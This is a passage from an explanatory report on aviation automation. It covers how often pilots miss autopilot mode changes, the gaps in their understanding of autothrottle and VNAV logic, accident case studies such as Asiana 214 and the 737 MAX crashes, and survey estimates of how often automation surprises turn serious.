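Björklund and colleagues (2006) ran a similar experiment with complete crews. Six crews flew a Boeing 737 simulator from Amsterdam to London twice, swapping roles between flights. According to Mumaw and colleagues, the modes changed 521 times over the 12 flights, and the researchers had usable eye data for 418 of these changes. Pilots looked at 47 percent of the 418 within ten seconds and another 13 percent in the next ten. They did not look at the remaining 40 percent within those 20 seconds. Sarter describes these as never checked, but pilots may have looked at them later.

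The pilot flying looked at 56 percent of the changes and the other pilot at 65 percent. The overall rate of 60 percent lies between the two, so it is probably an average for individual pilots and not the proportion of changes that at least one of them saw. If the two pilots had looked independently, neither would have looked at about 15 percent of the changes. But pilots may not look independently. In *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, Jarvis (2017) describes an experiment with 17 crews of Boeing 737 pilots, in which both pilots shifted their attention in the same direction when the autopilot was on. Jarvis suggests that some of what accident investigators call inadequate monitoring may be two pilots watching the same instruments.

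The crews were supposed to look at each mode change and call it out so that both pilots knew. They made only 146 callouts, and in 114 of these the pilot spoke before looking at the annunciation. A pilot who presses a button and immediately announces the expected mode is stating an intention, which the other pilot may mistake for a reading of the display.

People in the industry often quote a Boeing figure that 30 to 40 percent of annunciation changes go undetected. Rosenkrans takes it from a 2004 conference paper by Daniel Boorman and Randall Mumaw of Boeing, who attribute it only to "Boeing research" in the passage he quotes. It probably comes from the 747 study, which Boeing helped to run. Mumaw worked on both the study and the paper, and the 747 pilots' rates of 31, 34 and 40 percent fit the range almost exactly. Nobody appears to have confirmed the link in print.

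If that is the origin, "undetected" is the wrong word, because the 747 figures count mode changes that a pilot did not look at within 20 seconds. The real rate of missed changes could be lower, since pilots may look later or work out the mode from the aircraft's behavior. It could also be higher, since the VNAV ALT event and the false modes show that pilots can look at an annunciation without taking it in. The percentage is also a rate per mode change in a simulator. Most missed changes do not matter, and the percentage does not measure how often one does.

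### Not looking, not registering, not understanding

A pilot who does not respond to an annunciation may not have looked at it, may have looked without registering what it showed, or may have registered the mode without understanding what it would do. These failures can have the same effect on the flight, but they need different remedies.

Pilots can miss a mode change because they aren't looking at the display. A DC-9 captain reported to NASA that his first officer, while cleaning the cockpit with a wet wipe, accidentally knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into a climb. Continuous light turbulence hid the slow climb, and neither pilot noticed until the altitude alert went off when they were about 250 feet too high. In 1972, a similar lapse ended in the crash of Eastern Air Lines 401. The crew had set the autopilot to hold a low altitude while they investigated a suspected landing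 gear fault. One of them bumped the control column, which released the altitude hold. The aircraft descended for several minutes and hit the ground while all three crew members worked on the landing gear.

A small experiment by Diez and colleagues (2001), which Sarter also reviews, provides some evidence that pilots look at mode indications without registering them. Five Boeing 777 pilots flew a desktop simulator, and the researchers interrupted them several times to ask what they remembered of the instruments. The pilots recalled altitude, speed and position well. They often knew that some mode was engaged but could not name it, especially when it was a version of VNAV. They tended to have looked 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer at the indications they remembered. That is a large difference given that glances at the annunciations in the 747 study averaged 0.40 seconds, but five pilots are too few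 to support much.

The nine pilots who looked at VNAV ALT and did nothing are harder to classify. They may have seen "VNAV" and not taken in the "ALT", or they may have read it correctly without knowing that the aircraft would stay level. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, argue that eye tracking alone cannot settle this kind of question. It records where pilots look, but they can look at a display without taking it in.

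A pilot can look at a display without taking it in, for example while daydreaming or listening to a complicated instruction on the radio. People also miss unexpected things in plain view. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris (1999), almost half of the viewers who were following one part of the action in a video failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. The crew of Spanair 5022 ran the checklist that covers the flaps and did not notice that the flaps were in the wrong position for takeoff. Pilots can also take in a display without looking straight at it, as when they pick up a moving speed or altitude scale in peripheral vision.

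Mumaw and Billman recommend combining eye tracking with measures of what pilots do with the controls, what they say, what they can report when the display is hidden, and what they know about the mode when questioned afterward. They suggest that an appropriate control action may be the "gold standard", because a pilot who switches from VNAV ALT back to VNAV PTH before the descent has probably looked, noticed and understood. But when a pilot does not act, researchers cannot tell from that alone which step failed. The 747 researchers therefore tested the pilots' knowledge of the modes after the flight, and the gaps they found are part of the explanation.

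A louder or brighter cue mainly helps pilots who were not looking. Mumaw also studied hazard warnings more generally in *Analysis of alerting system failures in commercial aviation accidents*, a review of 46 airline accidents between 1998 and 2014. He found that in the vast majority, either no alert warned of the hazard or an alert occurred but did not help the crew enough. He sorted the failures by stage, which were detecting the problem, understanding it, choosing a response and carrying it out. An alert that gets a pilot's attention can still fail at any of the later stages.

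### Royal Majesty and Turkish Airlines 1951

On June 10, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. It was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with about 1,500 people on board, none of whom were injured. Within about an hour of leaving port, the cable to its GPS antenna had come loose. The GPS receiver then switched to dead reckoning, a mode in which it estimates the ship's position from its last known location, its heading and its speed. This estimate did not account for wind and current, so the ship drifted off its route by about half a mile every hour.

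The receiver gave a brief audible alarm when it lost the satellites. After that, the only sign on it was two abbreviations, "DR" for dead reckoning and "SOL" to show that it had no satellite solution, in letters much smaller than the position itself. The officers read positions off the receiver for more than a day but missed the abbreviations, which meant that the positions were unreliable. The autopilot accepted the estimated positions as real and steered by them, and the ship appeared to be on course on the radar map, which used the same source. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed both the officers' reliance on the automated bridge system and the design of that system.

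Pilots who watch speed and altitude rather than the mode annunciations at least see real values. The officers on the Royal Majesty relied on position readings that were wrong because they came from the mode the officers had missed. The position drifted gradually, so it never jumped in a way that would have made anyone check the receiver.

Turkish Airlines 1951, a Boeing 737-800, was approaching Amsterdam on February 25, 2009, when a faulty radio altimeter falsely indicated to the autothrottle that the aircraft was about to touch down. The autothrottle went into its landing mode and reduced thrust to idle, and the mode display changed to "RETARD". The autopilot, which used the other, working radio altimeter, continued to follow the glideslope. As the speed fell, it raised the nose to stay on the path, but the autothrottle did not add power.

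The crew had reason to find idle thrust normal. They had joined the glideslope from above, so the aircraft needed to descend and slow down, and for a while the wrong mode did what they wanted. They were also distracted. Mumaw and colleagues report that as the pilots started the landing checklist, they saw contradictory speedbrake indications, one that the speedbrakes were armed and another that they should not be armed. The cockpit voice recorder shows that the crew were trying to make sense of these and finish the checklist while the speed dropped below its target. The next clear warning was the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column when the aircraft is close to a stall. The crew could not recover, and nine people died.

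No eye tracker recorded where the pilots were looking, so it is unknown whether they missed "RETARD", saw it without registering it, or read it and assumed it was part of slowing down. Mumaw and colleagues judge that the pilots' limited understanding of the autopilot contributed to the distraction. The airspeed display, which pilots rely on more than the annunciations, also showed the problem, but the speed was below its target for well under a minute before the stick shaker went off. In the experiments, pilots could make up for a missed mode by watching what the aircraft did, but this crew was not watching the aircraft's behavior closely either.

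### Teaching pilots where to look

Airlines responded to monitoring failures partly by requiring callouts, but Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, note that accidents linked to lapses in monitoring continued. One reason may be that pilots can make a callout before looking at the mode display, as Björklund's crews did. In 1998 a committee of the airlines' US trade association recommended that pilots deliberately scan the annunciations to find out which modes are in force, and not only to confirm their own selections, since so many mode changes happen without a pilot selecting them.

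Telling pilots to pay more attention is unlikely to achieve this. Mumaw and colleagues cite research in which people's performance on a monitoring task declined within 15 minutes, even without interruptions. They conclude that pilots cannot stay fully aware throughout a duty period, which in the United States can last 14 hours, and that urging them to stay vigilant will not work.

The traditional alternative is to teach a scan, a regular order for checking the instruments. An FAA handbook on instrument flying describes a scan in which the pilot spends 80 to 90 percent of the time on the attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level and the nose is up or down, and glances quickly at everything else. That scan predates modern automation, is meant for flying by hand, and leaves little time for reading modes. Haslbeck and Zhang (2017) tracked the eyes of 51 airline pilots on a manual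 approach and found that short-haul pilots who moved between speed, altitude and heading in a triangle stayed closer to the runway's centerline beam than colleagues who kept returning to the attitude indicator. There was a crosswind, however, which may have favored pilots who checked the heading often.

Mumaw and colleagues found no study that had identified a good scan for the whole cockpit, and doubt that skilled monitoring consists of one. In their account, pilots look at an instrument expecting a particular indication and notice a problem when it shows something else. They suggest training that teaches the relevant concepts, briefs pilots on a particular flight, has them fly it in a simulator and then reviews what happened. They also suggest that the two pilots tell each other what they expect the automation to do, which indications would show otherwise, and when the monitoring pilot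 should speak up. They base these ideas on a review of studies of pilots, surgeons, drivers and others, and present them as promising but not proven in airline service.

Sarter's more recent review is no more conclusive. She held focus groups with 12 aviation professionals and talked to airlines that plan to use eye tracking in training, including systems that let an instructor see where a trainee is looking. She concludes that nobody has yet established what effective scanning looks like, for one pilot or for a crew, and that existing guidance describes the results pilots should achieve without explaining how to achieve them. Eye tracking could help an instructor find a trainee who never looks at the annunciations, but it would be less useful for one who, like the nine in the 747 study, looks at them without taking them in.

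AeroSafety World (2010) reported that pilots regarded mode transitions as a frequent source of errors and that some experienced pilots had developed their own strategies for them. One pilot described treating the automation "like a bad copilot" and watching everything the aircraft does while it changes modes. This focuses attention where mistakes are likely without requiring constant vigilance, but it depends on the pilot knowing that a transition is under way.

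## What operators know and do not know about the automation

Pilots need an accurate mental model of the automation to anticipate mode changes, but an inaccurate one can last for years without causing trouble. On the Boeing 737-300, for example, VNAV starts the descent from cruise only if the crew has already dialed a lower altitude into the mode control panel. Crews normally do this, so a pilot who does it out of habit, believing that the aircraft would descend anyway, gets the same descent as a pilot who knows the rule. If somebody forgets to set the altitude, the aircraft flies level past the top-of-descent point and slows down, and the pilot who does not know the rule has no idea why. Some of the pilots who wrote to Sarter and Woods had been surprised in this way.

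Good routine performance is poor evidence that operators understand the automation. Sarter and Woods looked for situations that expose a wrong mental model of the automation. They first surveyed pilots, in a study published in 1992, and then used the answers to design a simulated flight for an experiment published in 1994.

### What 135 pilots found surprising

Sarter and Woods sent questionnaires to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. These pilots were experienced, averaging about 7,700 flying hours, 940 of them on this aircraft. Two of the questions came from Earl Wiener's earlier survey of Boeing 757 pilots. In the new survey, 67 percent agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 percent that it still had modes and features they did not understand.

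Time on the aircraft made a difference to these answers. Among pilots with less than 1,200 hours on the 737-300, 79 percent were still being surprised, compared with roughly 40 percent of those with more. But only 15 percent of the pilots replied, and pilots with a story to tell may have been more likely to do so, so the percentages are a rough guide at best. The descriptions of particular incidents are more useful. Sarter and Woods sorted them by subject:

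| Subject | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vertical navigation (VNAV) modes | 63 |
| Entering data | 54 |
| Mode changes that nobody commanded | 28 |
| Rarely used modes and features | 14 |
| Odd commands from the flight director, which shows pilots how to steer | 11 |
| Keeping track of which targets are active | 10 |
| Too many methods for the same task | 10 |
| Data that do not carry over from one page to another | 9 |
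| Partial system failures | 3 |

Most of the VNAV reports concerned the path that the computer calculates for the aircraft. In 25 of them, pilots could not picture this path, so they could not anticipate or understand what the aircraft did to stay on it. Six reports described an approach mode that would not switch off. In one of these, air traffic control told a crew on final descent to hold altitude and turn 90 degrees left. The pilots pressed the buttons for altitude hold and heading select, but neither mode engaged, and they eventually turned off all the automation.

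Most of the reported data entry problems had a simpler cause. The airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, which needed different formats for the same entry, and the message "Invalid Entry" did not help pilots find the right format. Knowing the system well would have done little to prevent these problems.

The reports of data not carrying over between pages are a better example of a reasonable but wrong mental model. A pilot lowers the speed on the cruise page of the keyboard unit and assumes that the descent page will update too. The descent page keeps the old, higher speed, so the aircraft accelerates when it starts to descend.

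Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learn to fly the 737-300, over fifteen simulator sessions. The pilots mastered the basics in the first three of the course's six sessions. After that, their errors and questions came from not understanding how the parts of the system fit together. Many used what Sarter and Woods call recipes, sequences of steps that produce the right result without the pilot knowing how. A pilot might be able to describe what the autothrottle does during a normal takeoff but not work out what this meant for an aborted takeoff. Educational psychologists call this inert knowledge, which a person can recite but does not apply when it is needed.

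### Twenty pilots from Los Angeles to San Francisco

Twenty pilots each flew a 60-minute trip in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen already flew automated aircraft for their airline and averaged about 1,000 hours on them. The other six had almost finished their transition training. An instructor sat in the other seat and acted as air traffic control, while an observer recorded what the pilot did and introduced failures. Some of the tests were events in the flight. There was no time to stage the others, so the instructor described those situations during quiet moments and asked the pilot what he or she would do.

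Routine tasks went well. Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty changing the route, flying a holding pattern, setting up an instrument approach or entering altitude restrictions. But more than 14 had trouble with each of these:

- stopping a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on
- predicting the mode annunciations during a takeoff
- saying when go-around mode becomes available during an approach
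- getting out of approach mode once it has captured the radio beams to the runway
- explaining how the aircraft controls its speed in the two types of VNAV descent
- saying where each type of VNAV descent ends
- explaining what the loss of the glideslope signal does above and below 1,500 feet

The count of 14 seems to include pilots who were partly right. For instance, twelve knew where one type of VNAV descent ends, but only nine knew where the other ends. Some of these questions also require exact answers that a pilot could fly safely without knowing.

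A pilot may have to leave approach mode quickly to avoid another aircraft. Three pilots knew all three ways to do this and seven knew none. Fourteen suggested at least one method that would not have worked, such as pressing the approach button again or choosing another vertical mode. These were sensible guesses, and the crew in the survey had tried much the same thing. The captain at Nagoya appears to have had similar trouble with go-around mode.

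Only five of the 20 pilots expected to see annunciations for both of the important thrust modes during the takeoff roll. This helps explain why pilots miss annunciations, because a pilot who does not know which text should appear is unlikely to notice when it is wrong or missing.

### Stopping at 40 knots

The takeoff question is the clearest example of how a recipe can be right nearly all the time and still fail. To start a takeoff in the 737-300, the pilot pushes the throttles forward a little and presses a button, and the autothrottle advances them to takeoff thrust. The annunciation for this mode is "N1", a measure of engine speed. At 64 knots, the autothrottle changes to a mode called throttle hold, in which it stops moving the throttles and the pilot can move them freely. Below 64 knots, if the pilot pulls the throttles back, the autothrottle pushes them forward again to reach takeoff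 thrust.

How a pilot stops the aircraft depends on the mode. At 80 knots, the pilot only has to pull the throttles back, select reverse thrust and brake, but at 40 knots the pilot also has to disconnect the autothrottle.

Just before takeoff, the instructor asked each of the 20 pilots how they would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Sixteen described using the throttles, reversers and brakes but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When the instructor asked whether they would also disconnect it, three realized that they had missed a step. The other 13, 65 percent of the group, did not understand what the autothrottle was doing. Two of them weren't sure whether to disconnect it and said they would hold the levers back by hand just in case. The remaining four pilots gave the right answer at once, but one of them thought disconnecting it was simply standard procedure and did not know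 what would happen otherwise.

A few seconds after the pilot makes the standard response of pulling the levers back, the engines return to takeoff thrust. The pilot is still trying to stop, and is busy with the brakes and the reason for stopping. Some pilots argued afterward that they could have held the levers back. Sarter and Woods doubted that they would, since people who do not expect the levers to move have no reason to hold them. The experiment cannot settle this because nobody flew the maneuver. A pilot who kept a hand on the levers would probably feel them move, and at 40 knots there is usually plenty of runway left. The error need not end in an accident, but it adds a problem the pilot does not understand to one that already needs quick action.

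Pilots can go on believing that the throttles stay where they put them because they very rarely have to stop a takeoff below 64 knots. They have little reason to pull the throttles back before that speed, so every normal takeoff reinforces the belief.

### Why experience does not close the gaps

In the experiment, the pilots with line experience did much better than the trainees on only three of the tasks. One was programming a temporary descent to avoid traffic, which all 14 experienced pilots could do and five of the six trainees could not. Experienced pilots also made fewer slips. Five of the six trainees, but only two of the 14 experienced pilots, at some point entered a new target and forgot to activate a mode that would use it. Sarter and Woods found no major difference between the groups on the abandoned takeoff or the other questions that most pilots got wrong, though with only six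 trainees they could have missed a moderate one.

A larger study supports this. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave each of 202 airline pilots written descriptions of three events, from a set of five, in which working automation did something unexpected, and asked them to explain each one. They could use 178 of the questionnaires.

| Event | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
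|---|---|
| After a sharp turn toward the runway's radio beam, the aircraft flies through the beam | 83% |
| The pilot sets a new, lower altitude as the aircraft begins to level off, and it keeps climbing | 49% |
| The pilot selects a turn just after takeoff, and the aircraft flies straight ahead | 48% |
| The pilot enters a change of runway, and the aircraft stays on its old heading | 29% |
| The pilot programs a VNAV descent properly, and the aircraft misses its altitude restrictions | 21% |

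The first event is the easiest because a pilot flying by hand would have the same difficulty turning in time. The next two depend on autopilot rules that have no equivalent in hand flying. The last two require a pilot to know how the flight management computer stores and uses data that the displays do not show.

Captains in the study averaged 9,400 hours in automated aircraft and first officers 2,100, but flight experience, experience with automation, and source of training did not predict how well pilots did. The pilots were explaining events on paper, and some of those events might not occur on the aircraft they flew. A pilot may also handle an event well without being able to explain it. Even so, if thousands of hours on the line corrected mental models, the captains should have had some advantage.

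In the 1992 survey, pilots with more hours reported fewer surprises, but that doesn't necessarily mean they understood the system better. Pilots can be surprised less often because they learn to avoid the situations that surprise them. Sarter and Woods found that pilots tend to stick to a few methods, and that they treat the mode control panel as a separate, simpler system to fall back on when the keyboard unit becomes too much trouble. These choices are often good. In the experiment, 13 of the 14 experienced pilots used a simple panel mode for a low-altitude task that would have required a lot of typing in LNAV, VNAV's lateral counterpart. At 29,000 feet, where they had time to type, most chose VNAV. They had learned when to use each mode, but pilots who avoid a mode don't learn more about it.

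Training often starts pilots off with set procedures for using the automation. According to Mumaw, courses for pilots moving to automated aircraft taught how to operate the system but not why it behaves as it does or when to use which mode, and left pilots to learn those things on the job. Pilots learn set procedures quickly, and the procedures work on most flights. But Mauro and colleagues argue that limiting pilots to them only makes the automation look simpler, and leaves pilots without the understanding they need when a situation falls outside the procedures.

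Pilots have trouble learning how the automation works from routine flying because they have no instructor to ask and the system gives them little feedback about its internal state. Its behavior can therefore seem inconsistent. The runway change in Mauro and colleagues' study is an example. If the pilot enters the change before a point that both approaches share, the computer connects the new approach to the route. If the pilot enters it later, the computer may leave a gap in the route and hold the last heading. A pilot who does not know about the shared point sees the same entry work on one day and fail on another, and has no good way to work out the rule.

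Pilots may also not realize what they do not know. After the simulator flight, one told Sarter and Woods, "I never knew that I did not know this." They suspected that overconfidence was common, because pilots in the experiment had more and worse problems than the survey had led them to expect. The survey and the experiment involved different questions and different people, so this is only an indication. In Mauro and colleagues' study, fewer than 5 percent of the pilots said they knew little about automation. Pilots who rated the flight management system as more complex were better at explaining the VNAV event, which suggests that some of the others thought the system simpler than it is.

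Mauro and colleagues propose teaching pilots four things about each mode: what it controls, what data it uses, what its targets are, and what it will do when it reaches them or fails to. They do not think pilots need to know the engineering. The crew of Asiana 214 did not know some of these four things about HOLD, a mode in which the autothrottle controls nothing.

### Asiana 214

On July 6, 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco in good weather. Three of the 291 passengers died. The pilot flying was an experienced Airbus A320 captain with about 33 hours on the 777. The captain beside him had about 3,200 hours on the aircraft and was supervising a trainee for the first time.

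According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the trouble began when the aircraft was too high about five miles from the runway. To get down faster, the trainee selected flight level change, a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the panel. Less than a minute earlier, he had set that altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was now below 3,000 feet, so the automation started a climb.

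The trainee noticed at once that the aircraft was not doing what he wanted. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Because he had overridden the autothrottle in this mode, it changed to HOLD and stopped controlling the speed. He lowered the nose, and the aircraft came down toward the correct path with its engines at idle. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change to HOLD.

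At 500 feet, the aircraft was flying at 137 knots, the correct approach speed, but it was slowing quickly. It was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700. At about 200 feet, the crew realized they were low and slow, but they did not try to go around until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away.

Reading the annunciation might not have saved them, because the trainee was wrong about what the autothrottle would do. According to an NTSB investigator's remarks published by the Flight Safety Foundation, he wrongly thought that the autothrottle would go back to controlling speed after he had overridden it. He also relied on a feature that pilots call wake-up, which makes the autothrottle add power when the aircraft gets too slow. The 777 has this feature, but it does not work in HOLD.

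The exception is hard to guess. A participant in the NTSB's investigation, writing for Informa Markets, calls it a paradox that an autothrottle the pilot has disconnected will turn itself back on when the speed gets low, but one that is still connected and in HOLD will not respond. The instructor who taught the trainee's ground course did not understand this either, and the head of 777 training at a large US airline said that before the crash, pilots had not understood it well. According to AIN's *Asiana 214*, a trade press account of the NTSB's public meeting, one Asiana instructor knew of at least three times the autothrottle logic had confused other pilots.

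Sources disagree about how well Boeing documented this behavior. HindSight (2014), a European air safety magazine, notes that the aircraft displayed the mode in green on each pilot's main screen. But the NTSB concluded that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described the autothrottle and autopilot inadequately, which made a mode error more likely. The article from Informa Markets claims that neither mentioned the autothrottle's failure to wake up in HOLD. According to GBH's *NTSB* (2014), Asiana argued that Boeing should have designed the autothrottle to maintain speed in HOLD.

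Asiana's pilots had an informal practice for visual approaches of turning off both flight directors and then turning one back on. If both switches had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have changed to a mode that holds the selected speed, and it would have kept the aircraft at 137 knots. On this flight, the captain followed the practice loosely, and the two switches were never off together. A crew that followed it exactly could have landed safely without knowing that a side effect of the switches had maintained their speed.

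The crew's mistaken beliefs only partly explain the Asiana 214 accident. The NTSB also cited the badly managed descent, the failure to watch the airspeed and the late decision to go around as part of the probable cause, and fatigue as a contributing factor. Boeing had used the same autothrottle logic on its widebody aircraft since the early 1980s, so many crews must have flown for years with the same gap in their knowledge. They landed safely because they controlled the thrust themselves or noticed the speed in time. The Asiana crew had less reason to watch the speed because they believed the autothrottle was controlling it.

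### A function the crew had never heard of

The Boeing 737 MAX accidents also involved automation that pilots did not understand, but the pilots in the first one had no chance to learn about it. Lion Air 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two aircraft. Neither crew could overcome the effects of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight control computer that moves the stabilizer to push the nose down. Boeing added it so that the aircraft would feel and handle like the previous 737 model.

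Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* how MCAS changed the effect of a familiar action. Several automatic functions on a 737 can move the stabilizer, and a fault in one of them can drive it too far. As a safeguard, a switch at the base of the control column stops the stabilizer's electric motor when the pilot moves the column against the stabilizer's movement. If the autopilot is wrongly pushing the nose down, pulling back on the column stops the stabilizer. But Boeing designed MCAS to act when the pilot is pulling back, so the aircraft disables the switch while MCAS is active, and pulling back no longer stops the stabilizer.

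A designer who knows which function is active can predict exactly whether pulling back will help, but a pilot who does not know has no way to tell. Barshi and colleagues therefore say the system appears non-deterministic from the cockpit, although it follows fixed rules.

On Lion Air 610, the left angle-of-attack sensor was giving a false reading before MCAS activated. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's stick shaker began warning of a stall and did not stop. Alerts then showed that the captain's and first officer's instruments were giving different speeds and altitudes. The captain asked for the unreliable airspeed checklist, but the first officer had trouble finding it.

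When the crew retracted the flaps, as they would after any takeoff, they unknowingly armed MCAS, which soon began to push the nose down. The captain stopped it by extending the flaps a little and trimming the nose back up with the thumb switch on his control column. MCAS would not have started again with the flaps out, but one of the pilots raised them. It then activated 21 times, and each time the captain corrected it with the thumb switch, without mentioning it aloud. The aircraft was flying normally when he handed control to the first officer, who may not have known how much trimming it needed. The first officer did not trim enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

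Barshi and colleagues classify the problem as a mode error because the pilots could not determine what mode the system was in or predict what it would do. That is partly right under the narrower definitions in this report. MCAS is a mode because it determines how the aircraft responds when the pilot pulls back. Pulling back triggers a switch in the column that stops the stabilizer when the autopilot is moving it, but not when MCAS is. However, the record does not show that the captain was relying on that switch. He mainly used the thumb switch, which worked.

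The term "mode confusion" fits the Lion Air crew less well, because they did not know MCAS existed. If they had a false belief, it was that the functions they knew about were the only ones that could move the stabilizer, and studying the material they had been given would not have corrected it. The trainee on Asiana 214, by contrast, misunderstood a mode whose name was on the display in front of him, and better training could have taught him what it did.

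By the time of the Ethiopian 302 accident, pilots had heard about MCAS. Barshi and colleagues write that the crew "supposedly knew" about it and had recently reviewed the procedure for disabling it, so ignorance of MCAS cannot fully explain this second accident. The crew may have known the facts but been unable to use them in time, like some of the pilots Sarter and Woods asked about stopping a takeoff. Conditions on the flight were far worse than in that experiment. Barshi and colleagues write of the Lion Air flight that a stall warning close to the ground causes fear, which reduces the working memory needed to reason through a complicated problem.

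## From a routine surprise to an accident

Automation surprises are common in airline flying, but accidents that involve them are very rare. Woods and Sarter describe this pattern as a funnel. In full simulator flights, researchers regularly see misunderstandings between crews and automation. The same misunderstandings happen occasionally in airline service, mostly without significant consequences. They contribute substantially to a small number of near misses and accidents.

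Woods and Sarter call the harmless events precursors. They have good evidence that accidents begin with the same kinds of misreading, so researchers can learn how accidents start by studying the harmless events. The funnel does not show the stronger claim that surprises predict accidents, meaning that a fleet with twice as many surprises would have about twice as many crashes. Accidents are so rare that this claim would be hard to test.

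### How a minor event goes sour

Woods and Sarter use the term "going-sour accident" for an accident in which people and automation together turn a minor, recoverable event into a serious one through a series of wrong or missing actions, each based on a misunderstanding. The idea came from research on incidents in operating rooms. Investigators usually classify a crash like that of Air Inter 148 as controlled flight into terrain. Woods and Sarter suggest that "managed flight into terrain" would describe some of these accidents better, because the automation was flying and the crew was supervising it.

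They give two reasons why few events go this far. Pilots are usually skilled enough to avoid trouble or stop it early. Misunderstandings also tend to matter only when other things are going wrong, such as fatigue, poor coordination between the pilots, a situation their training did not cover, or a late handover from the automation to the crew. On Asiana 214, several of these occurred along with the misunderstanding about the autothrottle.

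Woods and Sarter also describe an escalation principle. As a situation becomes more unusual, faster or more critical, the crew has to monitor more, communicate more and divide its attention further. If somebody also has to find the right page or work out why a button has no effect, that work comes when the crew has the least time for it. The 737 crew that air traffic control turned off its final approach had to work out why altitude hold and heading select would not engage at the moment it needed both. The principle helps explain how one misreading leads to another, since a crew diagnosing the automation has less time to watch the speed.

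Automation can hide a growing problem. An autopilot may compensate for ice on a wing or a failing engine with no obvious sign until it reaches the limit of what it can do. The crew then takes over late, when the aircraft is already hard to control. Woods and Sarter call this a bumpy transfer of control.

The escalation principle is a generalization from case studies, stated without numbers. It explains why recovery gets harder but does not predict when a particular crew will stop coping.

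### Three surprises per pilot per year

The best figures on how often automation surprises become serious come from *Automation surprise* (De Boer and Hurts, 2017), a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots. De Boer and Hurts estimated that each pilot had about three surprises a year, and that every one to three years a pilot had one serious enough to report. Fewer than 10 percent of surprises led to an undesired aircraft state, meaning a position, speed, attitude or configuration that reduces safety margins. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and during duty periods of more than eight hours.

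*Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) gives more detail from the same survey, in which 180 of the 200 pilots described their most recent surprise. Many of these surprises must have been mild. One pilot explained that if a crew programs a new approach while already flying one, the aircraft may turn back toward the start of the approach. The pilot knew why this happened and was surprised only for a fraction of a second. In one of the 180 cases, the aircraft was damaged.

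One case in 180 is 0.56 percent, but an estimate based on a single case is very uncertain. An exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.014 to 3.1 percent, or from about 1 in 7,000 surprises to about 1 in 33. At the central estimate, a pilot who has three surprises a year would have one that damages the aircraft every 60 years. The interval gives a range of every 2,400 years to every 11 years.

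Even the central estimate probably overstates how often surprises cause serious damage. The typical pilot in the survey flew 28 flights a month and had a surprise about every four months, or once every 112 flights. If one surprise in 180 damaged the aircraft, damage would occur about once every 20,000 flights, and airliners do not have serious accidents nearly that often. The reported damage may have been slight, or the pilot may have described a memorable event instead of the latest one.

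Like any survey of surprises, this one also missed the confusions that pilots never noticed. Most of those were presumably harmless, so counting them would lower the share that end badly. But crews who stay confused until a fatal crash cannot answer a survey, and counting them would raise the share. The survey would have missed the crew of Korean Air Lines 007 for both reasons, since they apparently never noticed their error and did not survive it.

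The trade press has credited a second survey to the wrong person. Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise* credits Joris Field, of a "National Aerospace Library", with a survey of 145 airline pilots who averaged two mode confusions a year. The survey appears to come from *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* (Albano, Fregnani and de Andrade, 2022), which modeled its questions on the Dutch survey. The number of pilots, the average and the finding that vertical navigation causes the most trouble all match. Field co-wrote a paper on how pilots make sense of surprises, which De Boer and Dekker discuss, and this may be why the survey was credited to him.

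The Brazilian pilots reported an average of 2.01 mode confusions (± 0.40) in the past year. They chose from ranges such as "1 to 3", and using the midpoint of each range reproduces the average. Two pilots who chose the highest ranges account for about a ninth of the total, and one of them reported elsewhere being rarely confused. Without those two, the average would be about 1.8. A third of the pilots reported no mode confusion that year.

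When Albano and colleagues asked pilots about the consequences of mode confusion, 81 said it had not affected the flight, 40 had needed to correct the vertical path, 12 reported an unstable approach or a go-around, and one reported an accident without giving details. All 145 pilots seem to have answered, including the 11 who said they had never experienced mode confusion, so these proportions are approximate. Still, as in the Dutch survey, most events in this Brazilian survey were harmless, some needed correcting, and only one was serious, which is too few to estimate a rate.

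### What the FAA counted in accidents

The FAA's *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) covers the few surprises that end in severe failure. Its working group, which included Sarter and Woods, reviewed 26 accidents and 20 major incidents, meaning events that official bodies investigated but that did not meet the definition of an accident. The group also used 734 reports pilots had sent to NASA's confidential reporting system and data from trained observers on 9,155 ordinary flights.

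The group recorded mode selection errors in 7 of the 26 accidents (27 percent). It reviewed only accidents in which managing the flight path or the aircraft's energy played a part, and it warns that its percentages do not represent rates across all accidents.

The figure of seven is also uncertain. In an appendix, the FAA group re-examined the details and found that investigators had identified "only two" mode selection errors in the accidents and none in the major incidents. One concerned how the aircraft behaves in a VNAV descent, and the other the effect of manual inputs on the autopilot. The group may have meant two types of error, spread over seven accidents. If it meant two accidents, the share falls to 8 percent. The group adds that investigators may not have the data to identify these errors. On Air Inter 148, for example, none of the recorders stored the active mode.

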